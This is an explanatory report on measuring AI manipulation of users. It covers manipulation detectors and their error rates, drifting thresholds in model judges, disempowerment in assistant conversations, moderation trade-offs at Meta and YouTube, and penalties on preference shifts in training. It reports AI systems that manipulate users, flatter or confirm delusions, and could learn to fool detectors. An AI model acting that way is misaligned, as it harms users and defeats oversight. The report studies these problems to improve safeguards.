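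In tests with simulated users, more effective manipulation was harder to detect. The detector gave lower manipulation scores to malicious assistants that planned their approach before the conversation than to those that improvised. Yet the simulated users accepted the planners' advice 15% of the time after one recommendation and 36% after a second, compared with 2% and 6% for the improvisers. Real people may react differently.

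Language models often mistook non-manipulative conversations for manipulative ones in the MentalManip dataset, which contains 4,000 conversations from film scripts. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on the 899 dialogues that all three human labellers had called non-manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of them, or 35%, while Llama-2-13B flagged 879 and Llama-2-7B flagged 895. The researchers had noticed that models tended to mistake general rudeness, such as swearing, for manipulation. GPT-4 Turbo also missed about a third of the manipulative dialogues.

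Most dialogues in the finished dataset are manipulative, which makes precision look better than it would be in use. In the version limited to unanimous labels, 69% are manipulative, so flagging everything would give a precision of 69%. GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 79%. While building the dataset, Wang and colleagues used the same model to search a much larger collection of film dialogue and checked 1,378 of the conversations it flagged. Only 464 were manipulative, a precision of 34%.

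A newer model mostly shifted the threshold toward flagging more dialogues. In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024), GPT-4o caught 95% of the manipulative dialogues with a precision of 74%. If 69% of the test dialogues were manipulative, it also flagged roughly three quarters of the non-manipulative ones. These results are more than two years old, and current models may do much better. The dialogues also come from films, which makes them an odd test for a chatbot safeguard. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduces a dataset from reality television instead, arguing that films follow tropes and may not resemble everyday conversation.

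The table compares these results using d′, which equals z(recall) − z(false-positive rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve.

| Detector and test | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's judge, clear examples of cues | 94% | about 5% | 3.2 |
| Pi and colleagues, yes or no | 27% | 0.2% | 2.2 |
| Pi and colleagues, score of 2 or more | 80% | 2% | 2.9 |
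| GPT-4 Turbo, film dialogue | 68% | 35% | about 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, film dialogue | 95% | about 74% | about 1.0 |

(The recall for GPT-4 Turbo comes from a smaller sample than its false-positive rate.)

Each test in the table used different material, so the results don't rank the detectors. Pi and colleagues' detector, which combined GPT-4o with another model, flagged almost nothing benign, but GPT-4o flagged most of the harmless conversations in film dialogue. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o reacts to hostile language in both cases. Film characters often insult each other without manipulating anyone, whereas a malicious assistant stays polite. If so, a developer can't call a model too strict or too lenient without specifying the conversations it will read.

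### When human labellers disagree

Every error rate for film dialogue or manipulative cues depends on the human labels being right. Wang and colleagues gave each dialogue to three of their 17 student labellers, whose agreement was 0.596 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how common manipulation is in the dataset, this means that two labellers gave the same answer about 83% of the time. A detector that agreed with a labeller as often as another labeller does would also score about 83%, and a higher score might only mean that it had learned that labeller's habits.

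Agreement was much lower on Google DeepMind's borderline replies. On a small sample of them, Akbulut and colleagues compared experts' labels with the judge's and with laypeople's, using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 0 at chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge picks up the cues more consistently than laypeople do. That may be right, but 0.15 is still close to chance, and Krippendorff considered anything below 0.667 too low even for tentative conclusions. If laypeople also labelled the harder set, as seems likely, the judge's 57.3% accuracy is weak evidence of whether the judge or the labellers were wrong.

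Even modest labelling errors can make a detector look much worse than it is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative and a detector flags exactly those 50. Labellers correctly label 40 of them as manipulative, but also mislabel 38 (4%) of the 950 legitimate conversations, for a total of 78 labelled manipulative. Measured against these labels, the detector has a recall of 51% (40 of 78) and a precision of 80% (40 of 50).

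Labelling errors can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. If both the labellers and the detector treat frightening language as manipulation, both will mislabel an honest but frightening warning about smoking, and the researchers will count the detector's answer as correct. Comparing a language-model judge with crowd workers can't reveal errors that they share.

Researchers often handle disagreement between labellers by collecting several labels and using the majority. This works when labellers make independent mistakes, but not when they disagree about what manipulation is. Researchers can also drop the disputed cases. Wang and colleagues' dataset has a version with only unanimous labels, which omits 1,085 of the 4,000 dialogues. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 65.7% on that version and 63.2% on the version with majority labels. But a deployed safeguard has to handle disputed conversations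 too, so it seems better to report accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed cases, and for different groups of labellers. Readers can then see how much of the error rate depends on whose definition the researchers used.

### Different tasks, different manipulators

Researchers can avoid human labels by building tasks with a known right answer. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) did this for six language models across 13,590 scenarios. In a sales task, for instance, the model answered five questions about a product, and a simple program compared each answer with the product's true record, so a friendly tone did not improve the score of a model that hid a defect. The study measures how often models manipulate, which matters for estimating a base rate, but it does not measure how well detectors work.

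The models that manipulated most in one task were often not the most manipulative in another. For example, the most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in sales. Across the ten pairings of the first five tasks, the rank correlation averaged 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

The causes of the manipulation also varied by task. In tasks that rewarded false claims about the facts, such as sales, models misled people more when telling the truth would keep the models from succeeding. In tasks that rewarded misleading others about future actions, or acting against their interests, the model's instructions and rewards mattered more. Zaman and colleagues predicted that a sixth task, in which a model sorted a user's emails under hidden pressure to suppress some of them, would follow the second pattern, and it did for all six models.

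The average correlation of 0.055 is imprecise because it comes from only six models, and two unrelated rankings of six can easily show a correlation of 0.5 in either direction by chance. The tasks also measured different things. In one, "manipulation" meant contributing too little to a common pool, which is selfish but not necessarily deceptive. Even so, the results showed no sign of a stable tendency to manipulate that a developer could measure once and assume applies everywhere.

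*CogManip* (2026) used an AI judge to score 13 models on 15 manipulative strategies in 1,000 scenarios each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored significantly higher for manipulation than the other nine. Because these four also rank highly on a general leaderboard, the paper suggests that more capable models may pose a greater risk, though GPT-5.4 ranks second on that leaderboard and was not among the worst. Such a ranking can help a developer choose which models to examine, but it can't supply the base rate of manipulation for a shopping assistant or a companion chatbot. If the judge misclassifies one model's style as manipulation, the error will recur across that model's 1,000 scenarios.

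A developer therefore needs a separate estimate of the base rate, and probably a separate threshold, for each use of a model. In sales, the developer can also check claims against the product record.

### A threshold that moves by itself

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) found in August, in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, that the threshold a developer has chosen for a language-model judge can shift without anyone intending it. They asked three open-weight models to check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, using five wordings of the instructions. Before some of the checks, the context contained an earlier exchange in which the model had checked and then repaired a different solution. The text of the current task was the same with or without this exchange.

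After such an exchange, the models wrongly reported errors in correct solutions less often than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. The rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower across all 15 combinations of model and wording.

Fewer false alarms could mean better judgement or just greater reluctance to report errors. To distinguish the two, the researchers also tested the models on faulty solutions and calculated d′, which measures how well a model tells good solutions from bad, and the criterion, c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]. A higher c means that the checker needs more evidence before it reports an error. For Ministral-3-14B with the main wording, false alarms fell from 69.1% without an earlier exchange to 62.6% with one, and recall fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. As a result, c rose from −1.18 to −1.02 while d′ only rose from 1.37 to 1.40, so the threshold changed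 much more than the model's ability to tell good solutions from bad.

The criterion became more lenient in all 15 combinations, and 13 of the shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ remained significant, but d′ may still have changed, because the test for it was only half as sensitive and most of the estimates showed a slight increase. The researchers had excluded two other models that barely responded to differences in framing, and the effect was reversed in one of them.

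Greater leniency happened to help here. One of the researchers checked 50 of Ministral's original false alarms by hand and judged 41 to be plainly wrong. The same shift would be harmful in a safeguard where missing manipulation is much worse than blocking legitimate influence.

A model that flags suspicious messages and then rewrites them, with its earlier work still in context, might after a few rewrites let through messages it would have flagged at the start. Nobody has shown that this happens with manipulation judges, but a safeguard could easily create the conditions for it. Measuring the judge's accuracy on one message at a time would not reveal the problem, and checking only the flagged messages could even suggest that the judge had improved. Developers could guard against this by clearing the context between messages or by testing the judge with the kind of history it will have in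 use.

### Rates from real conversations

To set a threshold, a developer also needs to know how often models manipulate users without being told to. The large study that comes closest to measuring this is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or academic institutions. *Who's in Charge?* used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

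The most common severe form of disempowerment potential was the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some cases, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

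Neither figure measures how often manipulation occurs. Vulnerability describes the user, and the assistant may have treated that user well. Disempowerment potential describes what a conversation might lead to, whoever started it. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged. They may have given up too much of their own judgement, but the assistant didn't necessarily manipulate them by doing what they asked. Conversely, a chatbot could use guilt to push someone into a decision that happens to suit their values. That would be manipulation under a definition based on process, but it might not count as disempowerment.

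In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of emotional reliance on it. These estimates measure a condition of the user, not whether the chatbot manipulated them. People can become attached to a chatbot that has always been honest with them, as they do to radio presenters, and they can be manipulated, for example over a pension, without feeling any attachment.

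Counts like these are useful for finding conversations that deserve a closer look. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so ratings would be a bad way to find them. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different kinds of users may have begun leaving feedback.

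To measure the rate of manipulation directly, people would have to label a random sample of conversations, including ones that no detector had flagged. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten manipulative conversations. Labellers who caught all ten but also mislabelled 1% of the legitimate conversations as manipulative would report about 110, eleven times the true number.

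## Over- and under-enforcement in content moderation

Social media companies had to choose thresholds like these long before AI developers did. Their detectors scan billions of posts for threats, hate speech, nudity and fraud, and each company decides how confident a detector must be before the company removes a post. A company over-enforces when it removes posts that broke no rule, the counterpart of blocking legitimate influence. It under-enforces when it leaves up posts that did break a rule, the counterpart of missing manipulation.

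In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chose to reduce over-enforcement, knowing that under-enforcement would increase. It has since published figures relevant to both errors. Although nobody designed the change as a test, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment by comparing the periods before and after it.

### Meta raises its threshold

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the change on 7 January 2025 in the video *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*. He said that Meta's filters wrongly took down a lot of content, so the company would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Truth on the Market, 2025). He called this a trade-off because Meta would also catch less of the content it wanted to remove.

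According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems and sometimes required several layers of review before removing content. It kept searching for illegal and high-severity content, but for less severe violations it relied more on users to report a post first, though it still hid bullying from teenagers without waiting for a report. It also switched off and worked on automated systems that made too many mistakes, and gave others additional signals.

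Extra signals can make a detector more accurate, not just more cautious, so the results don't isolate the effect of the threshold. Meta also changed its rules at the same time. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that Meta relaxed restrictions on speech about gender and sexual identity and replaced its American fact-checkers with notes written by ordinary users.

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, just before the change, may have been mistakes, which would mean a precision of 80% to 90%. The estimate excludes its actions against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

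Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) followed with worldwide figures in December, reporting precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025 despite its title, reports a steady rate of mistakes in the fourth quarter, except when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

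Meta also reported its mistakes as a share of everything people posted, and in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on the two platforms. This measure is close to what earlier sections called the false-positive rate. Even a rate this low could mean many wrongful removals, because people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

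### What happened to the harmful posts

For missed violations, Meta publishes prevalence, the estimated share of content views in which someone saw a violation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explains that staff label samples of content. The estimate therefore includes violations that no detector flagged and no user reported.

Most categories stayed roughly level after the change. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content on Facebook moved much more:

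| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was reducing mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected the labels |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
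| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's explanation for the second quarter of 2025 is the most informative, because the company said that reducing one type of error had increased the other, even though it had every reason to present the change as having no downside. It then took further measures, including better guidance on enforcement. In the fourth quarter it adjusted its automated detection and prevalence fell, while the rate of mistakes stayed about the same outside the period of the bug. Meta had apparently found a way to reduce prevalence without losing the precision it had gained.

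Reported prevalence tripled between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026, but much of the increase came in the quarter when reviewers began to label samples differently, so nobody outside Meta can say how much of it users would have noticed. Meta has since changed the method again, using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models are used both to find violations and to measure how many remain, the statistics will also omit any type of post that both miss.

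### What precision and prevalence leave out

Precision covers only the posts that a platform removes, so a platform that correctly removed one post a year would have a precision of 100%, however many violating posts it left up.

The number of mistakes is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement hasn't improved. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* makes this objection to Meta's figures. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) gives it some support, reporting that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. At constant precision, that drop alone would have halved the number of harmless posts removed as spam. Facebook also acted on 3.4 million pieces of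 hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Engadget adds that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50% reduction in mistakes.

When Meta reduced content moderation, it may have given up about four correct removals for each mistake it avoided. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that Meta's systems automatically removed 35 million pieces of harmful content in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after it. If precision was 85% before the change, the middle of Meta's own estimate, and 90% afterwards, correct removals fell by about 14 million and mistaken ones by about 3.5 million. This rough estimate ranges from about two to nine correct removals lost per mistake avoided, depending on whether precision started at 80% or 90%.

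If the figure of four is right, the change was worthwhile only if removing a harmless post is at least four times as bad as leaving up a harmful one. That weighting is defensible for rude comments but hard to justify for death threats. The calculation applies overall precision figures to a narrower group of removals. It also assumes that people posted as much harmful material as before and that the rules stayed the same. The rules did change, so some of the 14 million would no longer count as violations.

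SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation, argued that Meta now measures prevalence by looser standards, so a stable figure could hide an increase in material that would have broken the old rules. It also argued that Meta finds fewer violations because it looks for fewer. The second argument applies to removals and counts of mistakes, but less to prevalence, because reviewers who label a sample can find a violation even if no detector was searching for it. The first argument applies most clearly to hateful conduct, where Meta rewrote the rules. Engadget notes that bullying is a separate category from hate speech.

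Even if the rules and labelling never changed, prevalence would depend on how much harmful material people post and how widely the platform spreads it, as well as on how much the platform removes. When a platform removes only a little, changes in removals barely affect prevalence. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech*, by the legal scholar Griffin, cites former employees' estimates that Facebook deleted around 5% of hate speech, and leaked internal documents with estimates in the low single figures. If Facebook removed 5 of every 100 hateful posts and then stopped, the number left up would rise from 95 to 100. Facebook reported a prevalence of 0.05% in 2021, and an increase of that size would not change the rounded figure. Those estimates are several years old and Meta's detectors may have improved a great deal, but a flat prevalence figure is weak evidence that a change in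 enforcement did no harm.

### Counts by Meta's critics

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter moderation, published its own count in June 2026 in *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. The researchers chose the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers, and collected nearly 8 million comments on their posts from the six months before and the six months after the change. An AI system picked out comments that probably broke Meta's current rules on violence, hateful conduct or bullying. The researchers judged both periods by the current rules, so their comparison avoids SMEX's objection about changing standards. They could collect only comments still on Facebook, so they were in effect counting misses.

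Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* reports a rise in abusive comments from 24,000 to 78,000. But Ynet reports that the sample also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments, partly because Meta had started recommending political content again. The last column of the table adjusts for that growth.

| | Six months before | Six months after | Change in number | Change per comment |
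|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | up about 66% |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | up about 71% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | no change |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | up about 28% |

A politician who receives four times as many threats is worse off, no matter how many friendly comments they also receive. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said representatives privately admit that fear of being targeted shapes how they vote. But the rate per comment is more relevant for judging the threshold, and it rose much less. Bullying is one of the areas where Meta had cut back its own searches, yet it didn't become more common per comment.

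The study has other limits. The AI system agreed with human checks about 79% of the time, so many individual comments may be misclassified. The comparison is still informative if the system erred equally often in both periods. The study had no control group of politicians on a platform that hadn't changed its policy, and a new president took office in the same month. CCDH wrote that the surge in abuse and the fall in enforcement "track one another almost exactly", but the study compares only one period before the change with one after, so many other changes would fit the same pattern.

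Meta's spokesman replied that the company could not address the study's claims because it had not received the study before publication, and that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". Both the study and Meta could be right, because prevalence is an average over everything people view on the platform, and abuse aimed at 100 politicians could quadruple without noticeably changing it. Read literally, the statement also compares months that nearly all came after the change. WIRED had sent Meta a list of the comments cited in the study, and many of them disappeared from Facebook hours before publication. If Meta removed them for breaking its rules, then by its own standard it had failed to catch them earlier.

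Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026) reports that researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, used Instagram's ordinary reporting tool to flag 150 accounts and 103 posts that they considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, about 7.5% in all. In 20 cases it replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. The 7.5% is not an estimate of recall, because Instagram may have disagreed with the League about what counts as extremist and the researchers didn't pick the items at random. But it is some evidence that user reports, which Meta now relies on for many violations, often achieve nothing. By Ynet's figures, user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million after the change, while automatic removals fell by nearly 18 million.

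### YouTube's opposite choice in 2020

YouTube chose to over-enforce at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it sent its human reviewers home. Normally its software flags videos and people check many of them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could have limited enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. Instead, it let the software remove videos without review and accepted that some of them would be harmless.

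YouTube's video removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.4 million in the second (Tubefilter, *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*). Software first detected 95% of the removed videos (Axios, *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 2020). Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50% (MyJoyOnline, 2020). YouTube put back 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter (TheWrap, *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*).

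The share of YouTube's removals that were mistakes was probably well below 50% but well above 1.4%, the share of removed videos that it restored. The 50% is probably too high because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and those who knew that they had broken no rule had more reason to appeal. The 1.4% is probably too low because many people with a legitimate complaint never file one. YouTube has said that in an ordinary quarter, its reviewers clear millions of videos that its software has flagged. Removing even a fraction of those without review would produce far more mistakes than appeals correct.

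Automated moderation, which YouTube treated as an emergency measure, is now common practice. TikTok removed about 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and its automated systems detected 97.4% of them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). TikTok reinstated about 6.3 million after appeals, roughly 3.3% of the number removed. The reinstatements give an approximate minimum for the number of mistaken removals, but no maximum.

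A more basic limitation of appeals is that they reveal only wrongful removals. A creator can appeal when a harmless video is removed, but nobody appeals when a harmful one stays up. A company that adjusted its thresholds only in response to successful appeals would keep raising them, because all its evidence would be of over-enforcement. After Meta raised its thresholds, appeals and restorations both fell, as one would expect whether the system had become more accurate or had simply stopped removing content.

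### Did Germany's NetzDG cause over-removal?

YouTube and Meta chose their own thresholds, although both were under political pressure. Germany tried to change platforms' thresholds by law. After failing to get the companies to regulate themselves, it adopted the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, in 2017 (Heldt, 2019, *Reading between the lines and the numbers*). The law required large platforms to run a complaints procedure and remove illegal content quickly. It threatened heavy fines for systematic failures but had no matching penalty for removing legal posts.

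Critics predicted that platforms would delete anything doubtful. Griffin draws on the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who calls this collateral censorship. If a company is liable for what its users say and gains little from any single post, it will protect itself by removing too much. In the threshold formula, the fine raises the platform's cost for a miss but not for a wrongful removal, so the platform should act on weaker evidence.

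The early figures did not support the most dramatic version of this prediction, though the prediction was reasonable. A Counter Extremism Project study of the law's first year found no flood of complaints and no general policy of deleting content before assessing it. Facebook removed 21.2% of the content that people reported under the law, and Twitter removed 10.8%. Platforms that deleted everything doubtful would presumably have removed a much larger share.

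These rates don't measure errors in either direction. A fifth of the reported posts came down, but some of those may have been legal, and some of the posts that stayed up may have been illegal. The rates also cover only complaints made under the law. The same study found that Facebook made the NetzDG complaint form difficult to fill in and preferred to remove large amounts of content under its own community standards. If the law made Facebook more cautious, the effect might have appeared in those removals instead.

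A later report, summarised by its authors in Tech Policy Press, found that most of the comments deleted from social media in Germany, France and Sweden had been legal. But platforms ban much that the law permits, so deleting a legal comment may still correctly apply a platform's rules. NetzDG also applied only in Germany, so if most deleted comments were legal in France and Sweden too, the German law is not the obvious explanation for the deletions.

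There is also little sign that the law reduced misses. Griffin interviewed civil society organisations that represent targets of hate speech, and they thought the law had done little to make such speech rarer or less visible. She attributes this to the law's reliance on complaints. Much hate speech reaches mainly sympathetic readers, who don't report it, and some people use the reporting tools maliciously against the groups the law was meant to protect. Interviews can't establish the size of an effect, and she used them partly because accessible data were scarce.

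The evidence doesn't show that NetzDG caused large-scale over-removal, but it isn't good enough to rule it out. To settle the question, researchers would have needed lawyers to label random samples of removed posts and posts left up, from both before and after the law took effect. Years after the law came into force, Kneschke, Michnic and colleagues were still working out possible criteria for defining over-blocking in their independent evaluation.

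### Applying this to manipulation

Meta's reports show why a developer should publish both error rates, and how it could measure the rate of missed manipulation. A developer can estimate precision by checking a sample of flagged conversations, but to estimate recall it must also check a random sample of unflagged ones. In the first section's invented example, the detector flagged 135 conversations, of which 40 were manipulative. If checks on the other 865 showed that about 1.2% were manipulative, the developer could estimate that the detector had missed about ten, and that its recall was about 80%.

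Labels must also stay consistent over time. Several increases in Meta's prevalence figures may only reflect better training of reviewers. A developer that changes its labelling instructions should relabel an old sample under the new ones, so that it can distinguish a change in its model from a change in its measurements. CCDH similarly judged both periods by one set of rules.

YouTube limited the damage from its mistakes by making the response milder. When software removed videos without human review, YouTube decided not to issue strikes against the creators' accounts unless it was very confident that the videos broke the rules. Meta lets people erase a first strike for a minor violation by completing a short course. People erased more than two million strikes this way in three months of 2025, and nearly half of those who answered a question about the rule said they hadn't known it. An AI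 developer can also use milder responses in doubtful cases, besides sending them to a reviewer. For example, it could let a suspicious message through with a correction attached and leave the conversation out of the training data.

Both companies also tried to act on weaker evidence where the harm was worse. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The additional removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently. A developer could make the same choice for conversations with children or about someone's life savings, and should expect the same kind of mistake. Such a policy can be hard to carry out, however. Meta said it would keep searching for the most severe violations, yet Security Management lists violence and incitement among the areas where the company scaled back.

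Platforms can reduce errors by improving their detectors as well as by moving thresholds. In early tests described in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), new AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, while its overall precision held up. These are Meta's claims about its own product, but if they are right, some of the painful choices of 2020 and 2025 resulted partly from poor detectors.

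### Where the comparison fails

Outsiders know almost everything they do about moderation errors because posts are public. CCDH could collect millions of comments without Meta's permission, and journalists could send the company a list of examples. But researchers can study private conversations with an AI assistant only if the developer gives them access or users donate their own. Users who donate may differ from those who don't. For example, someone who is ashamed of having been flattered into a bad decision is unlikely to donate the conversation.

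A moderator can usually judge a post by itself or with a few surrounding replies. A death threat can be identified from one comment, but a companion chatbot's effort to turn a user against a friend is spread over many evenings. This makes manipulation harder to measure as well as to detect. A developer that measures prevalence per message may count none in a year of gradual manipulation, while one that measures it per user has to keep and examine a year of that person's private conversations.

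Meta searches for severe violations and waits for users to report the rest. It can do this because the target of an insult usually knows about it, though many violations still go unreported. Victims of manipulation often don't know there is anything to report, so a developer that copied this policy would in practice ignore the less severe cases.

The greatest difference is that a social media company judges what other people say, while an AI developer judges its own system. If YouTube removes a video, its creator knows and can appeal. But if training has made an assistant too cautious to give the woman with the savings a frank comparison of funds, no author has lost any work and she has no removal to appeal, so the developer lacks even the one-sided correction that appeals provide.

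Because the developer controls the model, it also has advantages that no platform has. It can ask the model the same question a thousand times before release and count how often the answer misleads. It can have the model rewrite a frightening message to keep the facts and remove the false deadline, whereas a platform can hardly rewrite its users' posts. The assistant has no right of free expression to weigh against the user's interests, although the user still has an interest in hearing what the assistant would have said.

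An AI developer has more to lose than a platform from an honest count of manipulation. A platform can blame a manipulative post on whoever wrote it, but a developer that finds manipulation in its assistant's replies has found a fault in its own product, perhaps one that keeps customers coming back. The developer also holds nearly all the records that anyone would need to check its figures.

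## Penalties on preference change in training

A social media platform can act only on what people have already posted, but an AI developer can train its system to influence people less in the first place. One method is to reduce the system's reward whenever it changes what a user wants. In training, the system then maximises

reward − λ × measured shift

The measured shift is an estimate of how far the system has moved the user's preferences. The penalty strength, λ (lambda), is the reward the system loses per unit of shift. λ works as a threshold even though nobody has to flag a conversation, because influencing the user increases the system's net reward only if the extra reward is more than λ times the extra shift.

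Suppose a system can manipulate a user into a taste that keeps him clicking, which earns 3 extra points of reward, or teach him something useful, which earns 1 extra point. Each influence shifts his preferences by 2 units. (These numbers are invented.) The table shows the extra reward for each influence after the penalty.

| λ | Manipulation | Useful lesson | What the system learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
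| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Both |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Manipulate but not teach |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | Neither |

The penalty deters the lesson when λ is above 0.5, but it deters the manipulation only when λ is above 1.5. Raising λ gradually therefore blocks the legitimate influence first, and any λ high enough to stop the manipulation also stops the lesson.

This happens because both influences shift preferences by the same amount and the manipulation receives a higher reward. In general, the more rewarding an influence is, the stronger the penalty needed to deter it. That is sensible if the reward measures real benefit to the user, but if it measures clicks or thumbs-up, the influences that remain despite the penalty may well be the manipulative ones.

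A measure that distinguishes the two influences solves the problem. If the developer penalises a detector's estimated probability of manipulation instead of the shift, and the detector assigns 0.9 to the manipulation and 0.1 to the lesson, the penalty deters the manipulation when λ is above 3.3 and the lesson only when λ is above 10. Any value in between therefore deters only the manipulation, at least until the system learns to fool the detector.

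### Measuring a shift in preferences

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to measure shifts in recommender users' preferences. They trained a model to estimate a user's next preferences from records of what a recommender had shown people and what each person chose. A fixed rule converted each estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice, assuming that people more often choose items they value more. Training adjusted the estimates until the predicted choices matched the recorded ones.

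A developer can use such a model to test a recommender before releasing it. The developer generates a feed from the new recommender, samples a choice the user might make, adds both to the user's history and repeats. Many simulated histories give an estimate of how the user's preferences would develop.

The next step is to decide which changes in preference are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues listed a few changes they trusted, which they called safe shifts, rather than trying to define a bad change. They then measured how far a recommender departed from these safe shifts. The crudest safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the natural preference shift, which is how her preferences would develop without the recommender's influence. Ideally, this would be measured in someone who could see all the available content and fully control how her tastes changed. Nobody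 can collect data on such a person, so the researchers substituted a user whose feed is random.

They defined the distance between the actual and safe developments as

D = Σ E[value of the chosen item under actual preferences − value of the same item under safe preferences]

where E is the expected value and Σ adds up the steps of the interaction. Suppose the user picks a cookery clip that is worth 0.9 to her now, but would have been worth only 0.2 to her if she had developed naturally. That step adds 0.7 to the distance. The formula doesn't count every change in her tastes. If she has changed but keeps choosing items that she would have valued just as much anyway, the distance is zero.

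Subtracting λ times this distance from engagement has a simple interpretation. If R is engagement under the user's actual preferences and R_safe is the value of the same items under her safe preferences, then

R − λ(R − R_safe) = (1 − λ)R + λR_safe

The penalty therefore replaces part of the user's present judgement with the judgement she would have made otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the weight on her present preferences falls from 1 to 0. Carroll and colleagues gave equal weight to engagement under the actual, initial and natural preferences, which is equivalent to a penalty strength of one third on the distance from each of the initial and natural baselines.

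### What the penalty did in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They represented tastes and content as directions on a circle, and a user valued an item more the closer it was to her taste. The users started with tastes around 130°. Users chose more predictably near 80° and 270°, which let a recommender get more engagement, especially at 270°. Most users drifted towards 80° with random feeds, but a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them to 270°.

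The table gives the results when the researchers knew exactly how users' preferences changed. A short-sighted recommender maximises only the value of the next choice.

| Total value judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long-term, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
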